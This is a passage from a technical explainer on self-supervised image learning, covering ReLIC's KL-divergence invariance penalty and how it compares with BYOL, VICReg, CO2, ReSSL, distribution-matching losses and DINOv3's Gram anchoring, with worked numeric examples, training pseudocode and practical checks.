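The KL divergence is zero in the last three rows, including the one where both views resemble both camels. The contrastive loss differs across these rows and is lowest in the last.

The contrastive loss alone also discourages relying on the background, though less directly. Its derivative for the sand view is 0.59 for the desert camel and 0.08 for the pasture camel, so it already pushes much harder against the image with the same background. With β set to 1, the penalty raises the push against the desert camel from 0.59 to 1.09. In this example the penalty strengthens an existing pressure, which fits the result of von Kügelgen and colleagues that a contrastive loss with unlimited data and very many negatives isolates content without a penalty.

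### Comparing the embeddings directly

Two well-known methods use a pointwise invariance term instead. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced BYOL, which trains an online network to predict the target network's embedding of another view. Write $u$ for the prediction and $z'$ for the target's embedding. BYOL scales both to length one, and its loss is the squared distance between them:

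$$\left\lVert\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}-\frac{z'}{\lVert z'\rVert}\right\rVert^2=2-2\,\mathrm{sim}(u,z')$$

*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) averages the squared distance $\lVert z_i-z'_i\rVert^2$ over the batch without scaling the vectors. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) keeps this term unchanged.

In the worked example, the two views of the cow have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so their squared distance is 0.4. If we ignore BYOL's predictor (the small extra network that produces $u$), a pointwise term penalises all of this distance. Suppose the camels' embeddings are at right angles to each other and do not change between views. Then 0.32 of the 0.4 lies along the line joining them, and this part produces the KL divergence. The remaining 0.08 lies in directions at right angles to both camels, so it doesn't affect either view's similarities to them and the KL divergence doesn't penalise it.

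A pointwise term is therefore stricter. If no embedding depends on the view, every candidate has the same similarity in both distributions and the KL divergence is zero. The converse is false. Let $s_j$ and $s'_j$ be the similarities of candidate *j* in the two distributions, and let $Z$ and $Z'$ be the sums in the two denominators. If the distributions are equal, then

$$\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{Z}=\frac{e^{s'_j/\tau}}{Z'}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s_j-s'_j=\tau\,(\log Z-\log Z')$$

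The right-hand side is the same for every candidate, so zero KL divergence requires only that the two views' similarities differ by the same amount for every candidate. For instance, similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0 give the same distribution as 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2.

When both views pass through the same network, the constant must be zero, because the similarity between the two views of the cow is the same whichever view is the anchor. Even then, the embeddings of the two views can differ. If switching from the first view to the second flipped the sign of one entry in every image's embedding, each pair of images would keep its similarity when the views were swapped. The penalty would then be zero, although a pointwise term would penalise the flip. The example is contrived, because random augmentations give the encoder no stable first and second view, but it shows that matching similarities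 is a weaker requirement than matching embeddings.

The gap narrows as the number of candidates grows. If the candidates are fixed, the two distributions are equal only when the difference between the anchor's two embeddings has the same inner product with every candidate. The head in one version of ReLIC outputs 128 dimensions, so equal distributions over 129 candidates in general position would require the two embeddings to be identical. With fewer candidates, the embeddings can still differ in some directions within each batch, although new negatives in the next batch will constrain other directions.

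Both kinds of term compare the outputs of a network that follows the encoder, rather than the embedding that later tasks use. In ReLIC this network is the projection head, and in VICReg it is the expander. Bardes and colleagues write that one purpose of the expander is to remove the information by which the two views' representations differ. The encoder can therefore keep some information about the background that the later network removes.

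A low invariance loss is not evidence of a good representation. In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with only the squared distance between views as its loss. The network collapsed. Its loss fell to zero, its outputs stopped varying between images, and its accuracy under linear evaluation was 35.4%. After they added a layer that keeps the outputs varying and uncorrelated, accuracy rose to 84.4%, even though the loss was much higher.

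VICReg has a covariance term and a variance term, which penalises any embedding entry whose standard deviation over the batch falls below 1. BYOL has neither, and its loss admits collapsed solutions. Grill and colleagues report only that training did not converge to these solutions in their experiments. Liu, Suganuma and Okatani partly explain this in *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles*. They argue that BYOL's predictor and the blocked gradient through its target together implicitly encourage uncorrelated entries, which VICReg's covariance term encourages explicitly.

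### Within-class spread

Mitrovic and colleagues' argument that overlapping augmentations draw images of a class together rests on a lemma about within-class spread. They prove it for a Euclidean variant, which replaces the limit on the KL divergence with a limit on the distance between an image's embedding and that of its augmented copy:

$$\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_i^{a})\rVert^2\le\rho$$

This is a pointwise constraint. Zero KL divergence does not force embeddings to coincide, so the proof does not directly apply to ReLIC's loss.

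The lemma assumes that the images are bounded and that the encoder is Lipschitz with constant $L$, so small changes to the image cause only limited changes to the embedding. It also assumes that the encoder minimises the variant's loss with the constraint active, and that augmentation moves an image by a squared distance of at most $B$. If the tolerance satisfies $\rho\le B/(6L\kappa)$ for some κ of at least 1, then

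$$\sigma_f^2\le\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\sigma_x^2$$

Here $\sigma_x^2$ measures the spread of the images and $\sigma_f^2$ the spread of their embeddings. Halving the tolerance doubles the κ that the lemma allows, which halves the bound on the spread.

The proof starts with two overlapping photographs, meaning that augmentation can turn both into the same image. The two photographs' embeddings must lie near that image's embedding, so Mitrovic and colleagues bound the squared distance between the two by 2ρ. The bound should be 4ρ, because squared distances do not obey the triangle inequality, but this changes only the constants.

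Most pairs of cow photographs will not overlap directly, so the proof links them through chains of other photographs. It assumes that every pair overlaps with the same probability and applies known results on random graphs. Under these results, at most three or four links connect any two photographs. For 1,000 photographs, these results require each one to overlap with about 7 others for the chains to exist and about 24 for them to be that short.

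Real overlaps are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Cows on grass probably overlap with other cows on grass far more than with cows on beaches. If no chain of overlaps joins the two groups, the penalty can tighten each group while leaving them apart, and the embedding still separates cows by background. The lemma is therefore least informative in the case most relevant to spurious features. Mitrovic and colleagues acknowledge a related limit for a simpler version of the proof, in which each image overlaps with a fixed share of the others. That share depends on the augmentations, and if it is too small or the encoder is not smooth enough, there may be no tolerance that guarantees a smaller spread.

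Where the lemma does hold, it supplies the tight clustering that the existing bound on classification error had to assume.

**The linear discriminant ratio.** Mitrovic and colleagues also measured separation in trained networks that used the KL version of the loss. For two classes *k* and *k′* with average embeddings $\mu_k$ and $\mu_{k'}$, they computed

$$F_{\mathrm{LDA}}=\frac{\lVert\mu_k-\mu_{k'}\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j\in\mathcal{C}_k}\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2}$$

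where $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the set of images in class *k*. The ratio is high when the class averages are far apart or when the images within a class are close together, and either makes it easier for a linear classifier to separate the classes. On downsampled ImageNet validation images, the median for ReLIC was 162 higher than for SimCLR. The values for AMDIM, an older contrastive method, clustered near 20.

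Mitrovic and colleagues attribute the gap to smaller spread within classes. They may be right, but the ratio would also rise if the class averages moved apart, and they do not report spread and separation separately. The images also come from the same distribution as the training data. If most cows in that collection stand on grass, an encoder that groups images by grass could score well.

### CO2 and ReSSL

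Other researchers arrived at similar losses without a causal argument. *CO2* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2020), published the same year as ReLIC, adds a penalty on similarity distributions to MoCo's contrastive loss. The contrastive loss treats every other image as equally wrong, even when it shows the same kind of object. To address this, CO2 uses the similarities of one view as soft labels for the other. The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, where a network's own predictions serve as labels for unlabelled data.

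*ReSSL* (2021), published between ReLIC and ReLICv2, drops the contrastive loss and trains the online network only to match the target network's similarity distribution over a buffer of earlier images. *Relational Self-Supervised Learning* (Zheng, You and colleagues, 2022) extends the method and tests it on small networks such as MobileNet.

| | ReLIC | CO2 | ReSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Positive and negatives | Negatives only | Buffer of earlier images |
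| Candidates' embeddings | Views swap between the distributions | Same for both distributions | Same for both distributions |
| Temperature | Same for contrastive loss and penalty | Separate one for the penalty | Lower for the target |
| KL divergence | One direction | Average of both directions | One direction |
| Contrastive loss | Yes | Yes | No |

Leaving out the positive makes a large difference. In the worked example, the positive has 87% of the probability, so completely reversing the order of the camels gives a penalty of only 0.203. CO2 would compare only the camels. At the same temperature of 0.2, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 in one view and the reverse in the other, so the divergence is 1.52. As training with the contrastive loss moves nearly all the probability to the positive, ReLIC's penalty weakens but CO2's does not.

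Wei and colleagues also tracked how much the views disagreed during training on 100 ImageNet classes. With the contrastive loss alone, disagreement jumped early, as the network quickly learned to tell images apart. It later fell, but stayed well above the level CO2 reached with its penalty. This is direct evidence that, in a finite run, the contrastive loss reduces disagreement by itself and a penalty reduces it further.

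In the same setting, the penalty raised linear-evaluation accuracy from 63.6% to 69.2%, while the share of views that the network matched to the right image fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. Increasing the penalty's weight from 10 to 20 or more reduced the gain, possibly because the network then distinguished images less well. When Wei and colleagues gave every negative the same small probability, accuracy fell to 61.2%, so soft labels alone do not explain the improvement. On the full ImageNet, CO2 added 2.9 percentage points to MoCo but only 0.5 to the improved MoCo v2.

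ReSSL has no contrastive loss to prevent collapse, but its two temperatures seem to prevent it instead. The target's temperature is about 0.04 and the online network's is 0.1, so to match the target's distribution, the online network must make its differences in similarity about 2.5 times as large as the target's. This probably counteracts any drift towards uniform similarities. When *ReSSL* raised the target's temperature to 0.09, close to the online network's, accuracy fell to chance on all four small image datasets.

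ReSSL also augments the target's view only weakly, with a crop and a flip. On CIFAR-10 this gave 90.2% accuracy, compared with 86.2% when both networks received strongly augmented views. According to the paper, strong augmentation can destroy the object and make the target similarities unreliable. But a weakly augmented picture of a cow also keeps its green pasture, so the target distribution may rank other pasture scenes highly. The online network would then learn to reproduce that ranking from whatever traces of the pasture remain in its own view. For this reason, ReLIC's causal argument supports using a wide range of styles. The experiments in *ReSSL* measure ordinary accuracy and don't test whether weak augmentation also makes the network rely more on backgrounds.

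## How the loss is trained in practice

### One training step

The pseudocode below performs one step of ReLIC with a target network. `f` and `g` are the online and target encoders. `h` is the online head, a projector followed by BYOL's predictor, and `q` is the target's projector.

```
def kl(log_p, log_q):
    p = exp(log_p)
    return stop_gradient(sum(p * log_p)) - sum(p * log_q)

v1, v2 = augment(x), augment(x)
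o1, o2 = unit(h(f(v1))), unit(h(f(v2)))
t1, t2 = stop_gradient(unit(q(g(v1))), unit(q(g(v2))))

neg   = sample_other_images(n)
log_p = log_softmax(similarity(o1, t2, neg) / tau)
log_q = log_softmax(similarity(o2, t1, neg) / tau)

contrast   = -(log_p[positive] + log_q[positive]) / 2
invariance = (kl(log_p, log_q) + kl(log_q, log_p)) / 2
loss       = mean(contrast + beta * invariance)

f, h = optimiser_step(f, h, gradient(loss))
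g, q = gamma * (g, q) + (1 - gamma) * (f, projector(h))
```

For the photograph of the cow on pasture, `v1` might be the wide crop and `v2` the tight one. Both crops go through both networks, and `unit` scales each output to length one. The step then computes one set of similarities between the online embedding of the wide crop and the target embeddings of the tight crop and the negatives, and a second set with the two crops swapped. The negatives in both sets must come from the same images, because the KL divergence compares the distributions entry by entry.

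The log-softmax gives the logarithms of the probabilities directly. Computing the softmax first and then taking the logarithm can fail in 16-bit arithmetic, which many people use to save memory. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponentials for similarities of 1 and −1 differ by a factor of e²⁰, so the smaller probability rounds to zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

The gradient updates only the online network. Mitrovic and colleagues use batches of 4,096 images and the LARS optimiser, which scales each layer's step to the size of its weights. They train for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). The learning rate warms up over the first 10 epochs, then decays along a cosine curve. The base rate is 0.2 with a target network and 0.3 without one. They multiply it by the batch size divided by 256, so the learning rate peaks at 3.2 or 4.8.

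The last line moves the target network a small step towards the online one. Mitrovic and colleagues start γ at 0.996 and raise it to 1 by the end of training, so the target averages over roughly the last 250 steps at first and hardly moves at the end. In a 300-epoch ablation on ReLICv2, Tomasev and colleagues found that linear-evaluation accuracy on ImageNet was 73.5% at γ = 0, where the target is a copy of the online network, and 75.5% at γ = 0.99. Accuracy fell to 70.5% at γ = 0.999, which is worse than with no lag, and to 39.6% at γ = 1, where the target keeps its random initial weights throughout training.

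The pseudocode follows the order of operations in the ReLICv2 appendix but corrects the inputs to the loss function. The appendix passes in only the online output of the first view and the target output of the second. These are enough for the contrastive loss, but the KL divergence also needs the online output of the second view and the target output of the first.

### Which factors receive gradient

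Write $p$ for the similarity distribution of the first view and $q$ for that of the second. Tomasev and colleagues write the KL divergence as

$$\mathrm{sg}\Big[\sum_j p(j)\log p(j)\Big]-\sum_j p(j)\log q(j)$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves the value of its input unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. Gradient flows through both $p$ and $\log q$ in the second sum, but not through $p$ or $\log p$ in the first. It reaches only the anchor's online embedding, because the candidates come from the target network.

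Tomasev and colleagues write that the stop-gradient operator avoids degenerate solutions. The formula suggests that it does so by preventing training from lowering the first sum, which is the negative entropy of $p$. Without the operator, training could lower this sum by flattening $p$ towards the uniform distribution that a collapsed encoder produces.

It also has a side effect. The gradient through $\log q$ is proportional to the difference between the distributions, as in the earlier worked example, so it is zero when they match. The gradient through $p$ behaves differently. If $s_k$ is the similarity of candidate *k* in the first distribution, the derivative of the expression above is

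$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_k}=-\frac{p(k)}{\tau}\Big(\log q(k)-\sum_j p(j)\log q(j)\Big)$$

This derivative is generally not zero, even when the distributions match. Suppose that, at a temperature of 0.2, both views of the cow give probability 0.867 to the other view and 0.117 and 0.016 to two camels. The derivatives with respect to the similarities $s_k$ are −1.29, 1.00 and 0.29. Gradient descent therefore raises the similarity to the other view and lowers the similarity to both camels, even though the distributions already match. The derivative for the other view is about twice as large in magnitude as that of the contrastive loss, which is −0.67.

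As printed, the term both aligns and sharpens the distributions. Sharpening helps when the top candidate is correct. Early in training, however, the top candidate may be wrong, such as a camel on the same pasture, and the term would then reinforce the mistake.

Alternatively, the gradient can be stopped through every occurrence of $p$. Only $\log q$ then receives gradient, and the term aligns $q$ with $p$ without sharpening. The objective in the original ReLIC paper has no stop-gradient. All three versions give the same loss value but train the network differently, so anyone who reimplements ReLIC has to choose between them and can't detect the difference from the loss on a single batch.

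### Direction, temperature, negatives and weight

The KL divergence is asymmetric. It is large when the first distribution gives substantial probability to a candidate to which the second gives very little. Suppose one view gives the right match a probability of 0.98 and two camels 0.01 each, while the other view gives them 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 because it shares a background with the first camel. The divergence is 1.57 if the view with the shared background comes first and 0.62 if it comes second. ReLIC sums over both orders, so both values enter the loss. Using only one order would save computation, but the loss for the same disagreement would then depend on which view came first.

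Temperature affects the penalty more than one might expect. The table uses the earlier example of a cow where pasture meets beach, with similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0 in one view and 0.8, 0.0 and 0.4 in the other.

| Temperature | Contrastive loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| 0.2 | 0.143 | 0.203 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.120 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.042 |

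At a low temperature, the right match gets nearly all the probability, so the disagreement about the camels adds little to the penalty. At a high temperature, both distributions are nearly flat, so they agree whatever the encoder does. The penalty is strongest at an intermediate temperature that depends on the similarities.

Neither paper reports a temperature for ImageNet. Tomasev and colleagues used 0.2 to train on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images. Mitrovic and colleagues used 1.0 for Atari games, but they left out the projection head and did not scale the embeddings to length one, so that value doesn't carry over to images.

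Both papers draw a random subset of the batch as negatives to reduce false negatives, which are images of the same kind of object that the contrastive loss pushes apart. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a batch of 4,096 contains about four other images of an average class, while ten random negatives include an image of the same class only about 1% of the time.

Tomasev and colleagues tried ten settings from 1 to 4,096 negatives, and ImageNet accuracy varied only from 75.1% to 75.5%. They conclude that ten negatives are enough and that using the whole batch is among the worst choices. The results support the first conclusion, but the second is doubtful because 2,000 negatives did exactly as well as ten, and differences of 0.2 points may be noise. The result for a single negative is surprising, since the similarity distribution then has only two entries, so the penalty can compare only one number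 per image. Using new negatives at every step may make up for this. ImageNet accuracy also can't show whether a larger set of negatives would make the encoder less sensitive to backgrounds.

Neither paper reports the weight on the penalty for ImageNet. For JFT-300M, Tomasev and colleagues list a "contrast scale" of 0.3 and an "invariance scale" of 2.0, or 1.0 for one of the three training lengths. If these numbers multiply the two terms, as their names suggest, β is 6.7 or 3.3 in the notation with one weight. In the example at a temperature of 0.2, the weighted penalty would be 0.41 and the weighted contrastive loss 0.04, so the penalty was probably a major part of the objective in those runs. Wei and colleagues found with CO2 that too large a weight can hurt.

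### Several large views and a few small ones

ReLIC makes two views of each image, while ReLICv2 makes four large views (224 × 224 pixels) and two small ones (96 × 96). A large view covers from about 10% to all of the image, and a small view covers 5% to 14%.

Using more large views exposes the network to more styles of the same image in a single step. Tomasev and colleagues also alter the views differently. They blur every even-numbered view but only 10% of the odd-numbered ones, and they solarise only odd-numbered views, each with a probability of 20%.

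The small views also force the encoder to recognise a cow from whichever part is visible, because a small crop may contain the cow's head but not its legs. They tend to cut away much of the background too. Tomasev and colleagues warn against using many small views, because each one hides different features. An encoder that has to give all of them the same similarities may drop any feature that is often out of frame, including core features such as the cow's legs.

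Only large views pass through the target network, so only they serve as targets. Small views update the online network. Restricting targets to large views makes sense because a small crop can miss the cow completely. If a crop of bare grass supplied the target, the network would learn to give a view of the whole cow the same similarities as grass.

The loss compares each of the six online outputs with each of the four target outputs and averages over the 24 comparisons. Four of these compare a large view with itself, so their KL divergence is zero and they contribute only an easy contrastive task. The six views need about twice as much computation per image as ReLIC's two, since small views have less than a fifth of the pixels of large ones.

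Tomasev and colleagues leave unclear how to compute the KL divergence between a small and a large view. Their definition requires the large view's similarities to candidates in their small views. Those candidates would have to come from the target network, which never processes small views. A workable fix is to compare both views with the same set of large target views. The small view's distribution always comes first in the divergence, so if an implementer stops all gradient through the first distribution, the small views get no gradient from the penalty. In that case, the large view should go first instead.

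### Saliency masks

Crops and colour shifts seldom remove a background completely, so ReLICv2 adds an augmentation that keeps the main object and replaces everything else with a uniform grey. A saliency mask marks which pixels belong to the object. Producing masks normally requires images that people have outlined by hand, but Tomasev and colleagues wanted a method without labels, so they trained a network to produce the masks in four steps.

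1. They took 2,500 random ImageNet images and computed rough masks for each with four older, hand-designed algorithms. These algorithms use no labels and make many mistakes.
2. For each algorithm, they trained a network to refine its masks over three rounds. This procedure comes from DeepUSPS, an existing method for detecting salient objects.
3. They trained a final network for 200 epochs on the refined masks from all four algorithms together.
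4. They ran the final network on every image in the ImageNet training set.

The original DeepUSPS starts from a network trained on labelled street scenes. Tomasev and colleagues replaced that network with a double-width ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without labels. When they doubled the mask network's training set to 5,000 images, the network overfitted and its masks got worse.

ReLICv2 replaces each large view with its masked version with a probability of 0.1, and skips masks that cover less than 5% of the image. It fills the background with a random grey level for each image. This adds variety to the backgrounds and prevents a new shortcut, since a fixed black background would be a feature that masked images share.

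Masking works because the loss compares masked views with unmasked ones. If one view shows the cow on pasture and the other shows it on grey, the two similarity distributions can match only if the pasture has little influence on either. With a masking probability of 0.1, exactly one view is masked in 18% of the pairs of different large views. This share reaches 50% at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at a probability of 1, when every large view has a grey background and only the small views still show the scenery. This may partly explain why, in runs of 300 epochs, masking every large view lowered accuracy from 75.2% without masks to 73.7%.

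The masks also have to be reasonably accurate. Tomasev and colleagues tried masks made of random pixels, and even the best of these gave 74.1%, lower than using no masks. A random mask hides parts of the animal, so the augmentation no longer preserves content, which the causal argument requires it to do. Tomasev and colleagues also report that the learned masks are less accurate when the object and the background have similar colours, such as a camel on sand, so the encoder gets the least help on those images.

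The published pseudocode mistakenly overwrites the original image whenever it applies a mask, so every later view of that image is also masked. If the code were run as written, the fourth large view would have a mask 34% of the time instead of 10%. The small views, which should have no mask, would also have one 34% of the time. An implementation should draw each large view from the unmodified image.

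### A public PyTorch implementation

The GitHub user filipbasara0 (2023), in *ReLIC*, published a compact PyTorch implementation that people can install as a package. It keeps the main structure of an online and a target encoder, a projection head, a contrastive loss and an invariance penalty. According to its documentation, it departs from the papers in several ways:

- It trains on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of small images, mostly with a ResNet-18 and for 100 epochs. The papers use ImageNet, ResNet-50 and larger networks, and 1,000 epochs.
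- The head has 64 outputs, compared with 128 in the version of ReLIC without a target network.
- γ starts at 0.99 for CIFAR-10, and the options let the user change it at fixed intervals. Mitrovic and colleagues start at 0.996 and change it smoothly at every step.
- It supports any number of large and small views, as ReLICv2 requires, but the documentation mentions no saliency masks.
- The options include no setting for the number of negatives, which the papers treat as a choice to tune.
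- It offers a different contrastive loss as an experiment. This loss, from the image-and-text method SigLIP, scores each pair of images separately instead of using a softmax. filipbasara0 describes it as less stable and slightly worse.

The page for release 0.1.2 on PyPI, the Python package index, gives a training command for CIFAR-10 with a temperature of 5. If the code divides similarities by this number, as the papers do, the three candidates in the cow example get nearly equal probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, which leaves the penalty almost nothing to compare. If the code multiplies by 5, the setting is equivalent to a temperature of 0.2, which Tomasev and colleagues used on JFT-300M. Anyone who copies the command into other code should check which convention applies. The later documentation doesn't list a temperature option.

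Between that release and the later documentation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 71.1% to 82.5% with the same encoder and number of epochs. The documentation doesn't attribute the gain to any one change. On STL-10 the gain was only 1.0 to 1.6 points.

filipbasara0 also writes that the penalty "amplifies intra-class distances". Mitrovic and colleagues claim the opposite, that it brings images of the same class closer together. This is probably a slip in the description, but it could mislead a user who wants to check whether training is working. None of the reported results test the effect on spurious features, so the implementation is more useful for learning how the method works than as evidence for it.

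### Constraining the distribution of embeddings

ReLIC prevents collapse with negatives, and it also uses a target network and a stop-gradient. Some recent methods replace all of this with a direct requirement on how the embeddings of a batch spread out. They combine a pointwise invariance term with a penalty on the difference between the distribution of the embeddings and a fixed target distribution:

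$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z-z'\rVert^2+\lambda\,D(P_z,P_{\text{target}})$$

*KerJEPA* (2025) measures the difference $D$ with kernels, which are functions that score how close two points are. The name refers to joint-embedding predictive architectures, a family of methods that predict one view's embedding from another's. A standard kernel measure is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(z_1,z_2)-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,y)+\mathbb{E}\,k(y_1,y_2)$$

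The $z$ are embeddings, the $y$ are draws from the target distribution, and $k$ is the kernel. Suppose the embedding has a single entry, the target is a standard normal, and the kernel is $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. An encoder that gives every image the value 0 has an MMD² of 1 − 1.414 + 0.577, or about 0.16, while an encoder whose outputs follow the target distribution has an MMD² of 0. The MMD² term therefore penalizes collapse, even though collapse satisfies the pointwise term perfectly.

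When the target is a normal distribution, nearly every entry of an embedding is non-zero. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) instead uses a target whose negative values are set to zero, so embeddings that match it are sparse. If the distribution is centred on zero before rectification, about half of the entries are zero, and shifting the centre changes that share. The method compares the embeddings with samples from the target along random directions, which replaces a difficult high-dimensional comparison with many easy one-dimensional ones.

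Matching a whole distribution is stricter than the earlier method VICReg, which constrains only the spread of each entry and the correlations between entries. But it doesn't distinguish core features from spurious ones, so an encoder could spread images out according to their backgrounds and still match the target distribution. As in ReLIC, whether the encoder ignores the pasture depends on whether the pasture differs between the two views.

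### Checks during training

A practitioner should record the contrastive loss and the KL divergence separately, before and after weighting. With ten negatives, an encoder that scores all eleven candidates equally has a contrastive loss of log 11, or about 2.40. If the loss stays near that value and the KL divergence is close to zero, the encoder has probably collapsed or the temperature is too high. If both terms are close to zero early in training, the temperature may be too low, as in the first row of the table above. If the weighted KL divergence is a hundredth of the contrastive loss, it probably has little influence on the encoder, so the run is close to ordinary contrastive training.

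The spread of the embeddings is a more direct test for collapse. To measure it, one scales each embedding in a large batch to length one and computes the standard deviation of each entry across images. If the embeddings spread evenly in *d* dimensions, this value is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.088 for a head with 128 outputs. Values near zero mean that the outputs hardly depend on the image. Even when the value is close to $1/\sqrt{d}$, many entries can vary together and carry the same information, so the correlations between entries are also worth checking.

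Neither of these numbers reveals whether the encoder still relies on backgrounds. For that, one can collect images that share an animal or a background but not both, and compute

$$\Delta=\mathrm{sim}(\text{cow on pasture},\ \text{cow on beach})-\mathrm{sim}(\text{cow on pasture},\ \text{camel on pasture})$$

In the invented similarity matrix for the batch of four photographs, the wide crop of the cow has a similarity of 0.2 to the cow on the beach and 0.6 to the camel on pasture. Δ is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the background affects similarity more than the animal does. It is also useful to compare the cow on pasture with a picture of empty pasture, which should be no more similar to it than two unrelated images are to each other.

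If suitable photographs are scarce, one can cut animals out with saliency masks and paste them onto new backgrounds. All the test images should be made this way, or the encoder may respond to the cut edges. The backgrounds should be real scenes rather than the grey used for masking in training, because an encoder can learn to ignore grey and still respond to grass. Δ should be measured on both the encoder's output and the head's, because the head can discard information about the pasture that the encoder keeps.

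## Matching similarity matrices between two networks

ReLIC compares two similarity distributions for one image at a time, and both come from networks with identical or nearly identical weights. A related family of losses compares whole similarity matrices from any two networks that embed the same items. Usually one network is a teacher, which the loss leaves unchanged, and the other is the student being trained. The best-known example is Gram anchoring, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues introduced in *DINOv3* (2026) to train Meta's image encoder of the same name.

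### The Gram loss

Suppose both networks embed the same *N* items, which can be the photographs in a batch or small patches of a single photograph. Write $X$ for the matrix of the student's embeddings, one per row, and $Y$ for the teacher's. The Gram loss is the squared Frobenius norm of the difference between the two Gram matrices, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries:

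$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Gram}}=\lVert XX^\top-YY^\top\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,j}\left(x_i^\top x_j-y_i^\top y_j\right)^2$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ is *N* × *N* regardless of the embedding length, so the loss can compare a network that produces 768 numbers per item with one that produces 1,024. A pointwise invariance term needs an extra learned layer to convert one size into the other.

The Gram matrix also ignores how a network arranges its coordinates. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates vectors and may also reflect them, so that $QQ^\top=I$. Rotating all of the student's embeddings leaves the Gram matrix unchanged:

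$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top=XQQ^\top X^\top=XX^\top$$

The table shows invented embeddings of three photographs in three networks.

| Photograph | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cow, pasture) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| B (cow, beach) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| D (camel, pasture) | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.36, −0.8, 0.48) | (0.8, −0.6) |

In both network 1 and network 2, the similarity is 0.8 between A and B, 0.6 between A and D, and 0 between B and D. The Gram loss between the two networks is therefore zero, although they look unrelated. In network 3, A has a similarity of 0.6 to B, the other cow, and 0.8 to D, the other pasture scene. These two pairs each differ from network 1 by 0.2, and each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16.

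Gradient descent moves each student embedding towards items to which it is less similar than in the teacher, and away from items to which it is more similar. Before any normalisation, the direction for item *i* is

$$\sum_j\left(y_i^\top y_j-x_i^\top x_j\right)x_j$$

If network 3 is the student and network 1 the teacher, A moves towards B and away from D, so the student relies more on the animal. If the roles are swapped, the student relies more on the ground, because the loss only trains the student to match the teacher's similarities.

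Unlike ReLIC's KL divergence, which gives little weight to improbable candidates, the Gram loss weights all entries equally. It penalizes a change in similarity from 0.0 to 0.2 as much as a change from 0.6 to 0.8.

### Variants, cost and history

Researchers choose between several ways of measuring how two items relate. Each one ignores different changes to the embeddings.

| Quantity compared | Formula | Changes that leave it the same | Values to compare |
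|---|---|---|---|
| Inner products | $x_i^\top x_j$ | Rotation | $N^2$ |
| Cosine similarities (normalised rows) | $x_i^\top x_j/(\lVert x_i\rVert\lVert x_j\rVert)$ | Rotation, rescaling of any embedding | $N^2$ |
| Centred inner products | $(x_i-\bar{x})^\top(x_j-\bar{x})$ | Rotation, shifting all embeddings together | $N^2$ |
| Distances | $\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$ | Rotation, shifting all embeddings together | $N^2$ |
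| Angles | Angle at $x_j$ between $x_i$ and $x_k$ | Rotation, shifting, rescaling all embeddings together | $N^3$ |

Centring matters when all embeddings share a large component. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Linear CKA, a common measure of how similar two networks are, compares centred Gram matrices and ignores their overall scale, so it equals 1 when the two matrices are proportional.

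The number of entries in a similarity matrix grows with the square of the number of items. DINOv3 trains mostly on crops of 256 × 256 pixels and divides each into 256 patches, so each Gram matrix has 65,536 entries. An image of 4,096 × 4,096 pixels has 65,536 patches, and its matrix would have 4.3 billion entries and take up about 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Doubling an image's height and width multiplies the number of entries by 16.

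Similarity matrices of moderate size take little time to compute. Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026), in *Spatial Gram Alignment for Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, pool the patches of large images into grids of about 32 or 64 per side before comparing them. On one H100 processor, they measured 0.006 seconds to compute the Gram loss for four images, compared with 0.008 seconds for a pointwise alternative. These times exclude running the teacher, which often takes longer.

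Researchers were already matching Gram matrices by 2016 for style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting. Those matrices had the form $X^\top X$, which records which features occur together rather than which items are alike. The idea of comparing items came from knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Two methods from 2019, relational knowledge distillation and similarity-preserving knowledge distillation, trained the student to reproduce the teacher's relations among examples as well as its output for each one.

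*SigLino* uses a recent descendant of this method when distilling two separately trained encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, into one student. The student matches each teacher's embeddings pointwise, and a further loss term compares the distances between images in a batch. For pairs that the teacher places closer together than the median distance, this asymmetric term penalises the student only for moving them apart, and for the remaining pairs, only for moving them together.

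The benefit of the added term depends heavily on how people use the embeddings. When the student named images by comparing its DINOv3-style embeddings with embeddings of class names, average accuracy over seven datasets rose from 63.7% with pointwise matching alone to 77.5% with an ordinary distance loss and 77.7% with the asymmetric one. On CUB, a collection of bird species, the ordinary loss raised accuracy from 39.6% to 76.6%. Small pointwise errors can probably still scramble the short distances between similar birds. When the student classified images by their nearest neighbours, the averages over five datasets barely differed, at 81.6% with pointwise matching alone, 81.4% with the ordinary loss and 82.0% with the asymmetric one.

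### What a zero loss fixes

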